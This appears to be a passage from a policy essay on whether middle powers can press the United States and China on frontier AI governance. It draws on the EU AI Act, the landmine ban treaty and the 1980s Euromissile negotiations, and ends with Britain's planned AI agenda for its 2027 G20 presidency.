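The European Union's experience since 2025 is the best test so far of whether a large market can set terms for American AI companies. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers that lower steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules.

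The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, still took effect on time, and so did the Commission's power to enforce them. But the EU delayed its rules on high-risk uses, and in 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. American threats probably contributed to both decisions, but Europeans had their own reasons to want a delay. In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed to follow were late. The Commission had also proposed the delay five days before Lutnick met the ministers.

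Enforcing a rule is harder than keeping it in law. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the new power, and a large fine could revive the tariff threats. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He thinks middle powers harm themselves when they use domestic law to restrain frontier development, and that they should instead govern how people use AI.

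The EU was defending fairly modest duties that most leading American developers had already promised to meet. Demanding that they stop training larger models would provoke much more resistance, probably from European companies too.

### Landmines

The campaign against landmines succeeded without the largest military powers. Talks among all the main military powers had produced only partial limits by 1996, because every country had to consent. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The United States, China, Russia and India have never joined.

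American conduct still moved towards the ban on anti-personnel mines. Between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, the only recorded American use was of a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States stopped producing the mines in 1997 and destroyed millions of them. China says it has exported none since the mid-1990s. It has also destroyed many of its older mines and, since 2005, voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the ban, but it keeps a stockpile to defend its borders.

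The United States banned exports of anti-personnel landmines in 1992, five years before countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, when campaigners and a few senators were already drawing attention to the victims. The treaty therefore did not start American restraint, but it probably made it last longer, because armies that wanted to fight beside treaty members had to avoid involving them in the use of mines.

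The restraint on anti-personnel mines weakened when governments felt threatened. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send them to Ukraine, which belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

Mines were also relatively easy to give up. They are cheap, rich armies can often use other weapons instead, and photographs of injured children showed the harm they did. A large training run has no visible victims, and neither government thinks it can do without frontier models. A treaty among other countries might have more effect on a particular use of AI, such as weapons that choose human targets without anyone's approval. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert urges middle powers to keep arguing for responsible use even as the leading military powers lose interest.

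### Missiles in Europe

Allies can press a superpower to negotiate, as they did before the treaty that removed American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles in five European countries from 1983, while offering to negotiate limits. West Germany and other allies had insisted on the offer, partly because their voters would not accept the missiles without it.

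Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the missiles in Bonn in October 1981. The next month Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. The idea had support in West Germany's governing party. Some of Reagan's officials liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse, but when Moscow later accepted, Reagan could not easily abandon a position he had taken in public.

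Protesters did not stop the deployment of American missiles in West Germany. More than a million people demonstrated there in October 1983, but parliament approved the missiles that November by 286 votes to 226. Soviet negotiators walked out the next day. They returned in 1985, and in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate such missiles on both sides. By then the American missiles had arrived, and he badly wanted to cut military spending. NATO governments could reasonably argue that deployment had worked better than protest.

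European governments had the most influence where Washington needed something from them. The Netherlands put off its decision on hosting 48 missiles until November 1985 and never received them. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to give up 72 older West German missiles if the superpowers carried out their treaty, removing one of the last obstacles to it.

An ally that hosts American data centres might have similar influence over Washington, for instance by making permits for new sites depend on inspections. But the missiles had to be in Europe to serve their purpose, whereas the United States can build most data centres at home. China has few allies whose voters or sites could affect its decisions, so this pressure would fall mainly on the United States.

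### Dependence and divided interests

Middle powers rely on the countries they would be trying to influence. When Washington restricted two Anthropic models in June, European and Asian customers saw how easily it could cut them off. Siyi Liu (2026), of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that middle powers can still gain influence through trusted partnerships that combine their different strengths, without trying to make everything themselves. The Carnegie Endowment sees British AI hardware companies such as Fractile and OLIX as something Britain could offer Washington in a bargain. But a small company takes years to become indispensable, and the United States might buy it first.

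These countries also want different things. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* describes middle powers as driven by national interest. India wants access to advanced technology, the Gulf states want chips and customers, and many Europeans want safety rules. Washington could offer one member lower tariffs or more chips to leave the coalition, and the remaining members would then have to bear more of the burden. The coalition could punish members that left, but that threat might discourage countries from joining.

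Their laws also provide little basis for joint action. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. A group that asked Washington and Beijing for compulsory testing would be requesting a rule that most of its members do not have.

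A smaller group with a narrower aim would avoid some of these problems. Four governments that control essential supplies could act together more easily than forty, and they could ask for talks or a reporting requirement before seeking limits on training. Many governments still doubt that pressure would do much. Lee (2026) finds a common view in Southeast Asia that countries such as Japan, South Korea, India and Australia could change some American and Chinese policies but not the overall direction of the rivalry.

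Countries can also benefit from not joining a coalition. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls certain middle powers "technological swing states". A swing state has influence because both sides still hope to win its support, and it would lose some by committing to a coalition. But if enough countries kept their distance from both powers, a bargain might become harder. *The Closing Window* points out that the United States and China can now expect to bring their allies into an agreement. They could not count on that in a world with more independent powers.

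### Taking sides

China has good reason to fear that a coalition would become a tool of the United States. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have close security ties with Washington, and the Dutch have so far restricted exports of their best chipmaking machines to China but not to the United States. If the suppliers enforced a training limit only against Chinese companies, Beijing would treat it as another export control. The United States could equally distrust a coalition that relied on Chinese AI models and rare earths.

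The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* replies that middle powers can cooperate without being anti-American or anti-Chinese, and can keep their ties with both countries. That is convincing for shared research or purchasing, but neutrality is harder to maintain when the group imposes penalties, because the same penalty can hurt one country much more than the other. Members could publish the conditions for penalties in advance, impose the penalties on both countries on the same day and lift them for whichever complied. They could also begin with rewards, such as guaranteed access to testing centres, which neither country would have much reason to resent.

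Britain could try a milder approach in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI and presents Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, from the Greek news site Enikos (2026), relays a Politico account of a safety pact built on four principles of oversight, and also mentions American reservations, disagreements within Britain and a very tight timetable.

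In September a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Burnham needs both the United States and China on board to secure guardrails against losing control of AI. Requiring both would give each a veto over the text. Canada faced the same problem with landmines in 1997 and went ahead without the two countries. Its treaty could still protect people from mines laid by the countries that joined, but a British AI pact without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the companies that build frontier models.
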